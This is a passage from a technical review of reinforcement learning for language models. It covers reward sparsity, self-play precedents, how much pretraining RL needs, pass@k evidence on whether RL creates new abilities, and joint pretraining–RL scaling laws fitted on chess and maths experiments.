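| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |

Scaling laws suggest that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. A model that starts at the top of the table would therefore do most of its training at pass rates so low that pass-or-fail rewards are nearly useless.

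These figures are upper limits, and a model may not absorb all the available information. Some bits are also more useful than others. Ord gives the example of the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, which is of little use to anyone, whereas whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task. Pretraining text also rarely records how a writer noticed and fixed mistakes, but a model can learn this from its own attempts.

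Partial credit could raise the limit on how much information a reward carries. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. The information argument is therefore a good reason to think that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to acquire broad knowledge. It doesn't show that starting from scratch is impossible, and doing so has clearly worked for board games.

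### Why AlphaGo could drop its human start

AlphaGo learned from human games first, much as language models learn from text first. AlphaGo Zero beat its predecessor without that start, but the two also differed in design. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by training a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, a larger AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm and network design, plus human games and hand-designed features.

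AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, again starting from random play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that it overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and then lost none of 100 games against it.

The four hours are a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating the games. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times the training compute of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. That is roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days, nearly half of what OpenAI later used to pretrain GPT-3. DeepMind no longer started from human games, but training still took a very large amount of compute for its time.

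This may have worked because board games have a small set of possible moves, exact outcomes and an equal opponent. The small set of moves probably matters least. A Go player chooses among at most a few hundred moves each turn, but a game lasts so long that playing one particular winning game by chance would be even harder than guessing the five-token answer. Silver, Hubert and colleagues thought Go's simple moves and lack of draws might help a network learn, but AlphaZero also mastered chess and shogi, which have more complicated moves and allow draws.

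Having an equal opponent matters much more. A random Go player wins about half its games against another random player, even though both play badly. As the player improves, so does its opponent, and the win rate stays near 50%, where a win or loss carries the most information. The difficulty of a maths problem, by contrast, doesn't adjust to the model's ability.

Exact rules let a program score any finished game, however badly played, and look ahead during play. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move, and its network learned to match the move probabilities this search produced as well as to predict the winner. The search therefore gave the network a training signal at every position, rather than only one bit at the end of the game.

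A program can score some language tasks exactly, by checking a numerical answer or running tests on code. Two untrained language models could also compete, but the contest would need a rule for picking a winner between two strings of random tokens. A rule simple enough to do that probably wouldn't teach either model English.

DeepMind also trained a separate AlphaZero for each game. Ord notes that its superhuman Go agent couldn't have played even noughts and crosses. The board-game results are the best precedent for companies now pursuing AI that learns from experience alone, but they show mastery of only one task at a time, and language models are useful largely because they can do many.

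### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Researchers have rarely tried reinforcement learning on a language model with random parameters. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) reports one attempt, using a summarisation game that rewarded successful communication. To help the model, the researchers first trained it with several passes of next-word prediction, then alternated between prediction and the game. Even so, the reward did not rise in any of the four runs, and the models soon produced nonsense. Four failures with one small setup are weak evidence that the approach cannot work.

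The same problem appears outside language. The 2025 paper *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* compared pretrained and untrained agents in a simple grid world where reward was rare. The untrained agents could not learn, which suggests that the obstacle is the rarity of reward rather than anything specific to language.

Two methods bring reinforcement learning into pretraining. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has the model reason about the next token and rewards it for predicting correctly, so every token of ordinary text becomes a checkable problem. The odds of an untrained model earning a reward by chance are then no longer astronomical, because it would guess a single token correctly about once in 50,000 tries. It would still learn far more slowly than by being shown the correct token. *RLP* (2025) also applies reinforcement learning to a pretraining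 objective, but its experiments start from base models and partly pretrained checkpoints, so they don't test whether a model can do without ordinary pretraining.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early in pretraining reinforcement learning becomes effective. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints, and applied reinforcement learning directly to each. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone matched the usual sequence of supervised training on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning.

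By the 6ND rule, pretraining on 4 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, almost 90,000 times less than the K2 flagship. This seriously weakens any claim that reinforcement learning needs a huge pretrained model to have any effect. But it fits the exploration argument well, because the team sampled 32 attempts per question, and a model with a 2% chance on each attempt has about a 48% chance of at least one success.

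The early results also depended on the random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved while others that differed only in their seed did not, and the 18% comes from a run that improved. A fifth of the pretraining text was mathematics, far more than in a typical web corpus. On the harder MATH problems, direct reinforcement learning performed worse than the usual sequence throughout. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining narrowed that gap, but quadrupling the model's size did not.

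### How much pretraining is enough

Pretraining can help reinforcement learning even if only a minority of the training examples show the right method. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained small transformers to say whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the training examples showed the working, and the rest gave only the answer. After about 10 million examples of next-token prediction, the model's most likely response was still no better than a guess. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised its accuracy to 100%.

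When the researchers sampled from the pretrained model, it wrote out the working in a quarter of its responses, and those were all correct. In the rest it guessed, and was right half the time. Each round of training on only the correct responses therefore doubles the odds of showing the working, from 1:3 to 2:3 and then to 4:3. If only one response in a million showed the working, about 20 doublings would make the odds even, but the model would first need about a million attempts to produce one such response. For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of how rare these responses are. Even here, reinforcement learning sometimes failed when they started it too early in pretraining.

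A small amount of supervised training can also supply the first successes. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small pretrained models two operations on strings of digits and tested whether they could combine them. Nine checkpoints had no success in 64 tries at any test problem, and eight of them gained nothing from reinforcement learning. The ninth improved, but it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before reinforcement learning. In one model that knew both operations but never combined them successfully, 100 worked examples raised the success rate from zero to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%. Training on the examples took almost no compute, but the model had already been pretrained.

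Occasional early successes don't guarantee that a model will improve either. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that started with a 3.9% success rate on a maths task failed to learn from a sparse reward, but exceeded 85% with a dense reward, which gives more frequent feedback. Another model of similar size learned from both.

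There is therefore a strong theoretical case that reinforcement learning on language needs some pretrained start, at least when the reward comes only at the end of a long answer. How capable the pretrained model must be depends on the task. A model the size of the K2 flagship uses about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate a 10,000-token attempt. One success therefore takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP at a 1% pass rate, which is trivial, but about 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP at a pass rate of one in a billion. The latter is more than a fifth of the flagship's pretraining compute, and training needs many successes. A developer can make up for a somewhat weaker base model with more attempts, but each tenfold drop in the pass rate multiplies the compute per success by ten.

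The theory doesn't give the amount of pretraining needed to raise a pass rate from one in a billion to one in a hundred. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that next-token prediction tends to build coverage of good responses, but also warns that the usual measure of pretraining progress, the error in predicting text, can be a poor guide to that coverage. For grade-school maths, 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of pretraining was enough for reinforcement learning to get started. Only experiments can supply the figure for the much harder tasks that compute forecasts are about.

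## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

A base model can be good enough for reinforcement learning to start and still limit how far the training goes. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that the base model already has, a more ambitious target needs a better base model, however much compute goes into reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning can create abilities, pretraining may only need to make the base model good enough to start, and the developer could then improve it further by adding reinforcement learning compute alone. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* points out that a developer should put more compute into pretraining in the first case and into reinforcement learning in the second, though in its own chess models reinforcement learning did some of both.

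### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers usually test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the model's average success rate on a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model gets right with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Since p is unknown, researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. They estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k sampled answers that contain no correct one.

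Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k for large k. Suppose a test has ten problems and the base model solves each of them 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@100 is almost 100%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves six of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises to 54%, but its pass@100 falls to 60%. With nine or more attempts per problem, the base model solves more of the test.

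### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt at each problem, but their base models usually solved more problems when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the quantitative problems in Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model's success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than that of its reinforcement-learning version when each had 128 attempts.

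The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Lists of the individual problems each model solved are even better evidence for a ceiling. A trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, and its base model solved those 19 and four others. In one range of problems from a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 20, and the model it started from solved 23, including all but one of those 20.

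Luck probably doesn't explain the result, although a model with hundreds of attempts may hit on the right number by chance. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved, those with success rates below 5%. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K, the grade-school set, and for 5 of 6 on AIME, leaving out one ambiguous case. These samples are small, but the pattern was the same in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

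Distillation, by contrast, did expand the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning clearly beat its base model, whether the two were given few attempts at each problem or many. This gain relied on more inherited compute, because DeepSeek had already trained R1.

That result also counts against an older claim about instruction tuning. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues turned a 65-billion-parameter base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later tuning mostly teaches it a style and format. This may be roughly right for polite conversation, but supervised training on worked solutions can teach more than style. Such training substantially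 raised pass@32 on grade-school maths in the one-billion-parameter model that Bansal and colleagues pretrained. Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that a handful of examples was enough to teach models to combine programming operations in new ways, if the examples allowed no shortcuts.

### What a falling pass@k means

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning would lower pass@256 even if it taught the model something new. Training typically samples eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, which makes pass@256 practically 100%. Even if the true rate were only 1%, pass@256 would be 92%. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the range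 of answers the model gives, which can eliminate rare successes.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number of solvable problems dropped out. When the team updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. (This takes a method that penalises wrong answers outright rather than comparing attempts with their average.)

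So a drop in overall pass@256 doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new. This argument is weaker against Yue and colleagues' problem lists, which would have shown new successes even as old ones disappeared. The lists contained only one new success.

A model may also keep an ability it no longer uses. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution, so they could see which ones the model stopped finding. Pass@256 rose from 23% in the base model to 60% by step 50, then fell to 39% in the final model at step 275. Part of the early rise came from learning the answer format, because fewer than 3% of the base model's answers were in a valid format.

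The losses came mostly at the first step of a solution. For types of solution that the final model rarely started, it completed 1.8% on its own and 21.2% when the researchers supplied just the first number and operation. The step-50 model completed 11.3% with the same help, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions even though it had almost stopped starting them.

How much pass@256 matters in practice depends on whether anything can pick out a correct answer from the 256 attempts. A program can do this for code with good tests or for formal proofs. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts and search can turn rare correct answers into solved problems, so a model that loses those answers is less useful for such work. Without a checker, pass@1 is nearly all that matters to someone who asks a question once.

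When a task has many steps, greater reliability on each step can also amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this the "multiplicative barrier". A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time finishes the whole task about 0.1% of the time, and its chance of finishing at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) is 6%. If training raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it finishes 35% of the time, and pass@64 is nearly 100%. A researcher who tested the whole task would record a new ability, even though training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

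### Combining skills into new ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed an experiment in which they knew what the model could do before reinforcement learning. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of text, for instance by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first used supervised training to teach each function to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that nest one function inside another, rewarding only the correct final string.

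The researchers tested the model on functions they had left out of the reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning on problems with at most two nested functions, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three and from 1% to about 15% on problems with four. When the reinforcement learning used only single functions, accuracy on three-function problems was near zero. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers to the two-function problems never raised accuracy on three-function problems above 2.6%.

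The pass@k results depended on difficulty. With one or two functions, the trained model's lead over its starting point shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. With five functions, the lead grew from 4 percentage points on one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that Yue's benchmarks consisted largely of problems the base models could already solve, which left little need for reinforcement learning to teach anything new. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised separate maths skills with reinforcement learning but mostly failed problems that needed two at once. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because the training never rewarded combining the skills.

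*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar gain in a transformer. After reinforcement learning, the transformer solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. The researchers controlled all of the pretraining data, so the ability is less likely to have come from some unexamined part of it.

The component skills still had to come from earlier training. Yuan and colleagues' model transferred its ability to combine skills to Countdown, where it solved 35% of three-number puzzles, against 17% without the string practice. But the model needed prior supervised training in the basics of Countdown, and failed completely without it.

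Other experiments found that reinforcement learning needed more than component skills to build on. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it extended a model's ability to longer chains of algebra exercises only if the model's supervised training had included some two-part chains, even though the model could already do each part separately. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly with reinforcement learning on four-function string problems stayed below 3%. A supervised warm-up on combined functions took it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

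Qu argues that what reinforcement learning does depends on the model's state before training. If the model already produces whole solutions fairly often, training mainly makes it more reliable. If it has the component skills but rarely combines them, training can add something new, as long as the model sometimes produces a whole solution that can be rewarded. If it lacks the components, it usually needs supervised training first. Qu's string experiments with the small model Qwen3-1.7B fit this well. When the model had first seen 300 worked combinations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 75% to 99% and pass@64 from 89% to 100%. When it had seen only 100, pass@64 rose more, from 18% to 48%.

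This removes much of the conflict between *Select and Improve* and the work of Yuan and colleagues. Their model already solved about 5% of three-function problems before reinforcement learning, so it had some successes to build on.

### Long plateaus and sudden gains

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested reinforcement learning on problems where a model had shown no success. The researchers adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building machines that sort robots, into a programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. On one family of problems, the open model Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at every test problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, produced no improvement.

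The team then spent roughly 100 steps giving partial credit for each test passed before returning to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. The method failed on a harder family of problems from the same game, where the model never wrote a fully correct program even with partial credit.

A second set of tasks, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, gave a similarly mixed result. After training on separate effects, such as gravity and a moving container, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems in several new combinations of these effects, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as those with a ball in a perfectly repeating path.

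The base model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems, or 12,800 attempts in all, which suggests that its average success rate was below about 1 in 4,000, though not necessarily zero. Reinforcement learning may therefore have amplified something the model could already do, but only extremely rarely. This hardly matters for a compute forecast, because partial credit let the developers reach the ability without running thousands of failed attempts for each success.

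The plateau does affect how to interpret other experiments, since a team that stopped after 400 steps would have reported a failure. Sun and colleagues cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, which found gains beyond the base model on letter puzzles where that model did badly. But longer training lowered pass@256 in both Yue's and Chen's experiments, so training length can't be the whole explanation. The starting success rate again seems to matter more.

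### Real conflicts and different conditions

The table compares results before and after reinforcement learning. Countdown appears twice because the answer depends on which model counts as the starting point.

| Experiment | k | pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, competition maths | 256 | 10% → 28% | 69% → 64% |
| Zhou and Li, Countdown, from the base model | 256 | 0.1% → 29% | 23% → 39% |
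| Zhou and Li, Countdown, from step 50 | 256 | 5% → 29% | 60% → 39% |
| Qu, strings, after 100 worked combinations | 64 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Sun and colleagues, Manufactoria | 128 | 0% → nearly 100% | 0% → 100% |

Most of these results are compatible. Pass@k rose where it started low and some attempts earned reward during training, and it fell in two cases where it started at 60% or more.

Two disagreements are harder to explain. Ma and Anand found that supervised training taught models to combine operations, and that reinforcement learning maintained this skill but never extended it to deeper combinations. Their models had up to 32 billion parameters and included Llama-3.1-8B, from the model family in which Yuan and colleagues did find such an extension. The two studies used different tasks, but that alone doesn't explain why reinforcement learning deepened one skill and not the other.

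Researchers also disagree about what causes the narrowing. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models and found that both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. Pass@32 fell only when supervised training came first, so they attribute the narrowing to the supervised stage. This can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues also skipped that stage in their maths experiments and still saw narrowing. Bansal's models were much weaker to begin with, and 32 attempts may be too few to reveal the loss.

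Reinforcement learning can add abilities that the base model lacks on at least some synthetic tasks, but on ordinary maths benchmarks it has mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Enough pretraining for one task may also not be enough for a harder one, which may need component skills that the base model lacks.

The evidence for a ceiling also comes from very small amounts of reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, each with 128 problems and eight attempts per problem. Each attempt was limited to 8,192 tokens, so the whole run generated at most 3.8 billion tokens. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion. If each generated token takes 10N operations and each pretraining token takes 6N, the added compute was less than 0.04% of the inherited compute. For Cursor's Composer 2.5, the added training took more than five times the inherited compute, a ratio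 over 10,000 times higher.

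## Experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Most studies of what reinforcement learning adds start from one base model, or from a few that companies happened to release. They can't show how much reinforcement learning compute a better base model saves, which forecasters need to know to predict compute requirements. To measure this, researchers have to pretrain many models by different amounts, apply reinforcement learning to each, and count the compute of both stages in the same units.

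Jingyan Shen, Ang Li and colleagues varied pretraining and reinforcement learning together in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026). They used chess because the same experiments on large language models would have cost far too much.

### A chess version of the training pipeline

Chess also avoids two problems with language. Nobody knows everything a web corpus contains, so it is hard to tell whether a skill appeared in the pretraining data, and most benchmarks check only the final answer. The researchers chose every game in the chess corpus, and a chess program can judge every move. Models far too small to write good English can play reasonable chess. The vocabulary has 81 tokens, and each move takes four: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for events such as check or castling.

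In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in human chess games from Lichess. The team trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, with compute budgets between 6.5 × 10¹⁶ and 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The second stage was supervised training on 33,000 chess puzzles, each with a single correct line of play. The training text for each puzzle lists several possible continuations, which serve as reasoning written in chess moves, and then gives the best one. A single pretrained model with 200 million parameters generated these continuations for models of every size. The smallest models therefore benefited from a larger model's compute, and the team's compute totals don't account for this. The help probably mattered most to weak models, so the experiment may understate how much a model's own pretraining matters.

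The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 62,000 puzzles, with eight attempts at each. An attempt received a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 if any move differed. The team ran this stage on models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, starting from different amounts of pretraining. They trained 36 combinations of model size and pretraining, each for 1,000 to 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

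### The joint scaling law

In each run, the score rose in roughly a straight line as reinforcement learning compute multiplied, as it did on OpenAI's charts for o1. The height and slope of the line depended on pretraining. Shen and colleagues combined the 36 lines into one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the model's pass@1 on puzzles of medium difficulty. L is its pretraining loss, measured on human games that were not in its training data. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL the compute used for reinforcement learning. C_ref is a reference amount of compute, which the team fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP. The bracket is therefore the number of tenfold steps by which C_RL is above or below C_ref.

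The first term, f(L), is the score the model would have at the reference amount of reinforcement learning. The team's fitted version is

f(L) ≈ 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 L).

Cutting the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises this score from about 24% to 43%. The team estimates that no amount of pretraining would bring the loss below about 0.41, because human moves are partly unpredictable, so f can't rise above about 68%.

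The second term, g(N, T), is the slope, or how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The slope increases with the logarithms of both the number of pretraining tokens and the model size. Ten times as many tokens add about 1.7 percentage points to the slope, and a model ten times larger adds about one point.

The first term fits better than the second. The rank correlation between a model's loss and its score had an absolute value of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰, where 1 would mean that loss ranked the models perfectly. Loss therefore predicted scores better as reinforcement learning went on, whereas the correlation would have weakened if a long enough run made the starting point irrelevant. The correlation between the slope and the logarithm of the token count was 0.84.

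An invented example shows what the formula implies. Suppose that at C_ref = 10²⁰ a weakly pretrained model scores 0.40 with a slope of 0.05, and a strongly pretrained one scores 0.55 with a slope of 0.08. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, one tenfold step below the reference, the strong model scores 0.55 − 0.08 = 0.47. The weak model has to gain 0.07 over its reference score to match this, which takes 0.07 ÷ 0.05 = 1.4 tenfold steps. It gets there at 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, about 250 times what the strong model used. The factor grows with the target:

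| Reinforcement learning compute (FLOP) | Weak start | Strong start | Extra compute for the weak start to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.30 | 0.39 | 63 times |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.35 | 0.47 | 250 times |
| 10²⁰ | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1,000 times |

Even these factors may be too low, because they assume that the weak model's line stays straight. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough for their scores to begin levelling off. The team estimated the score that each of those ten runs would approach with unlimited reinforcement learning. These ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. If a weak model's ceiling is below the target score, no amount of reinforcement learning will get it there.

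### How to split a budget

A developer with a fixed compute budget can use the formula to decide how to split it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. The fitted law gives a best share of about 20% at 50 million parameters and 28% at 680 million. At small budgets, starting reinforcement learning earlier left more compute for it but didn't make up for the weaker base model. At larger budgets, further pretraining brought smaller returns, and reinforcement learning became the better use of additional compute.

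The score changes very little near the best split, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. The percentages also apply only to a developer that pays for both stages. Cursor's much larger share for Composer 2.5 doesn't conflict with them, because Cursor downloaded a pretrained base model.

A newer study suggests that the trend may reverse. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) derives the best split of compute between training stages for a very simple learner. In the model, pretraining finds the useful features in the data, and the later stages learn a rule that uses them. Supervised training corrects each of six decisions separately, though some of the corrections are wrong. Reinforcement learning gives a reward only when all six decisions are right.

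In Patel and colleagues' experiments, too, pretraining took the largest share of the best budget, but the share for reinforcement learning rose and then fell as the total grew. Longer supervised training kept improving the final performance after reinforcement learning, so it was worth giving it more compute. The chess team used the same supervised stage for every model, so it could not shift compute this way. Patel and colleagues do not count the resources needed to obtain correct worked examples. When they made the examples less accurate, the best share for reinforcement learning went up. Whether that share rises or falls at large budgets may therefore depend on how many good demonstrations a developer can get.

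The best split of compute also depends on the measure of success. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 throughout the chess experiments, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Adding compute to pretraining often raised pass@16 more than adding the same amount to reinforcement learning. A developer that can check sixteen answers and keep the right one should therefore put more compute into pretraining than the 20% to 28% figures imply.

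Pass@16 may have stayed flat partly because training repeated the same puzzles. At 256 puzzles per step, runs of 1,000 to 5,000 steps go through the chess set about 4 to 20 times, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated passes through the same problems eliminate rare correct answers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that never repeated a task, in which both the average score and the best score among several attempts rose throughout.

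### Easy and hard puzzles

Shen and colleagues compared the probability that a model with 50 million parameters gave to each legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's top three already, and reinforcement learning made it more likely. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that the model already ranked highly.

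In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Supervised training spread the probability over many moves. After 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the right move had become the most likely, though a different wrong move still had substantial probability.

If reinforcement learning only sharpened the model's original probability distribution, raising all the old probabilities to the same power and rescaling them would reproduce the new ones. The best such fit accounted for about 17% of the change, so training did more than sharpen the distribution, but some of the remaining change was harmful. This helps explain why pass@16 stayed flat, since the puzzles that became solvable were offset by others where the model became more likely to make a mistake it already favored.

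Reinforcement learning also led the models to consider more and better candidate moves, but they didn't look further ahead and still rarely worked out long solutions.

### Checks on mathematics and code

The chess team repeated part of the experiment with a language model of about 1 billion parameters. They took 14 versions of the model, pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens, 70% of them mathematical text. They then gave each version the same supervised training on worked solutions and the same kind of reinforcement learning on maths problems. Versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count.

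This makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to chess, but the check is much weaker than the original experiment. All 14 versions come from one model of one size, so loss and token count change together and there is no way to tell which of them matters.

Cursor ran a smaller test on a model closer to commercial ones, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which has 30 billion parameters. The company gave it small, medium and large amounts of further pretraining on code, then put all three versions through the same brief supervised stage and an identical reinforcement learning run. The lower a version's loss, the higher the reward it earned. Three data points are too few to establish the mathematical form of that relationship, and every version had already been through Alibaba's full pretraining. But the test does show that more pretraining can still improve the results of reinforcement learning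 in a model that already codes well. Cursor had a commercial reason to run it, since the company was about to pay for further pretraining of the much larger Kimi K2.5.

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which higher scores after supervised training did not reliably predict higher scores after reinforcement learning, while loss on unseen data was a better predictor. A developer that chose its base model by benchmark score alone might therefore miss the one that would perform best after reinforcement learning.

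### When more pretraining doesn't help

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained more than 100 language models with 1 or 4 billion parameters and varied each stage in turn. They pretrained on general educational web text, continued on mostly mathematical text, and then used supervised training and reinforcement learning on maths problems. In the table, every model received the same 50 billion tokens in the second of these stages. The scores are for the model's single most likely answer:

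| Parameters | General pretraining tokens | Maths score before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% |

Reinforcement learning raises the score by 4.4 to 6.0 points in every row, and the gain does not clearly grow with general pretraining. This differs from the chess result, where more tokens meant a steeper slope. For the smaller model, quadrupling the general pretraining raised the final score by only 2 points. Qi and colleagues found that returns fell off sharply beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and that scores on some tasks outside mathematics declined.

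Pretraining on mathematical text had a much larger effect. Without it, reinforcement learning could leave the model worse than supervised training alone, and the gain from reinforcement learning tended to grow as the mathematical text increased. This probably explains the difference from chess, where every pretraining token comes from the same game as the puzzles, whereas a web page about history does little for algebra. Bansal and colleagues' experiment with extra mathematical text is consistent with this.

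The levelling off also fits the joint law, which ties the final score to pretraining loss. Loss falls more slowly as tokens accumulate, so the final score should flatten too.

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence in *EvoLM* for the value of starting reinforcement learning from a stronger pretrained model. The larger model scored higher with 160 billion tokens of pretraining and no reinforcement learning than with 80 billion tokens of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because in the 1-billion-parameter model that Qi and colleagues tested, accuracy stopped improving after about 8 to 16 passes through the problems. The comparison doesn't hold compute equal, though, since pretraining on the additional 80 billion tokens took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

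Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, show that a small amount of the right pretraining can be enough. They wrote word problems that put the same arithmetic in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems of up to 20 operations in a common setting, and on only two-operation problems, or none, in a rare setting. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally.

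Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the models' skill to the rare setting when that setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less. At 1%, the models learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. That 1% is 100 million tokens of the 10-billion-token corpus, and training on it takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by the 6ND rule. So a part of pretraining can be indispensable even though it takes very little compute.

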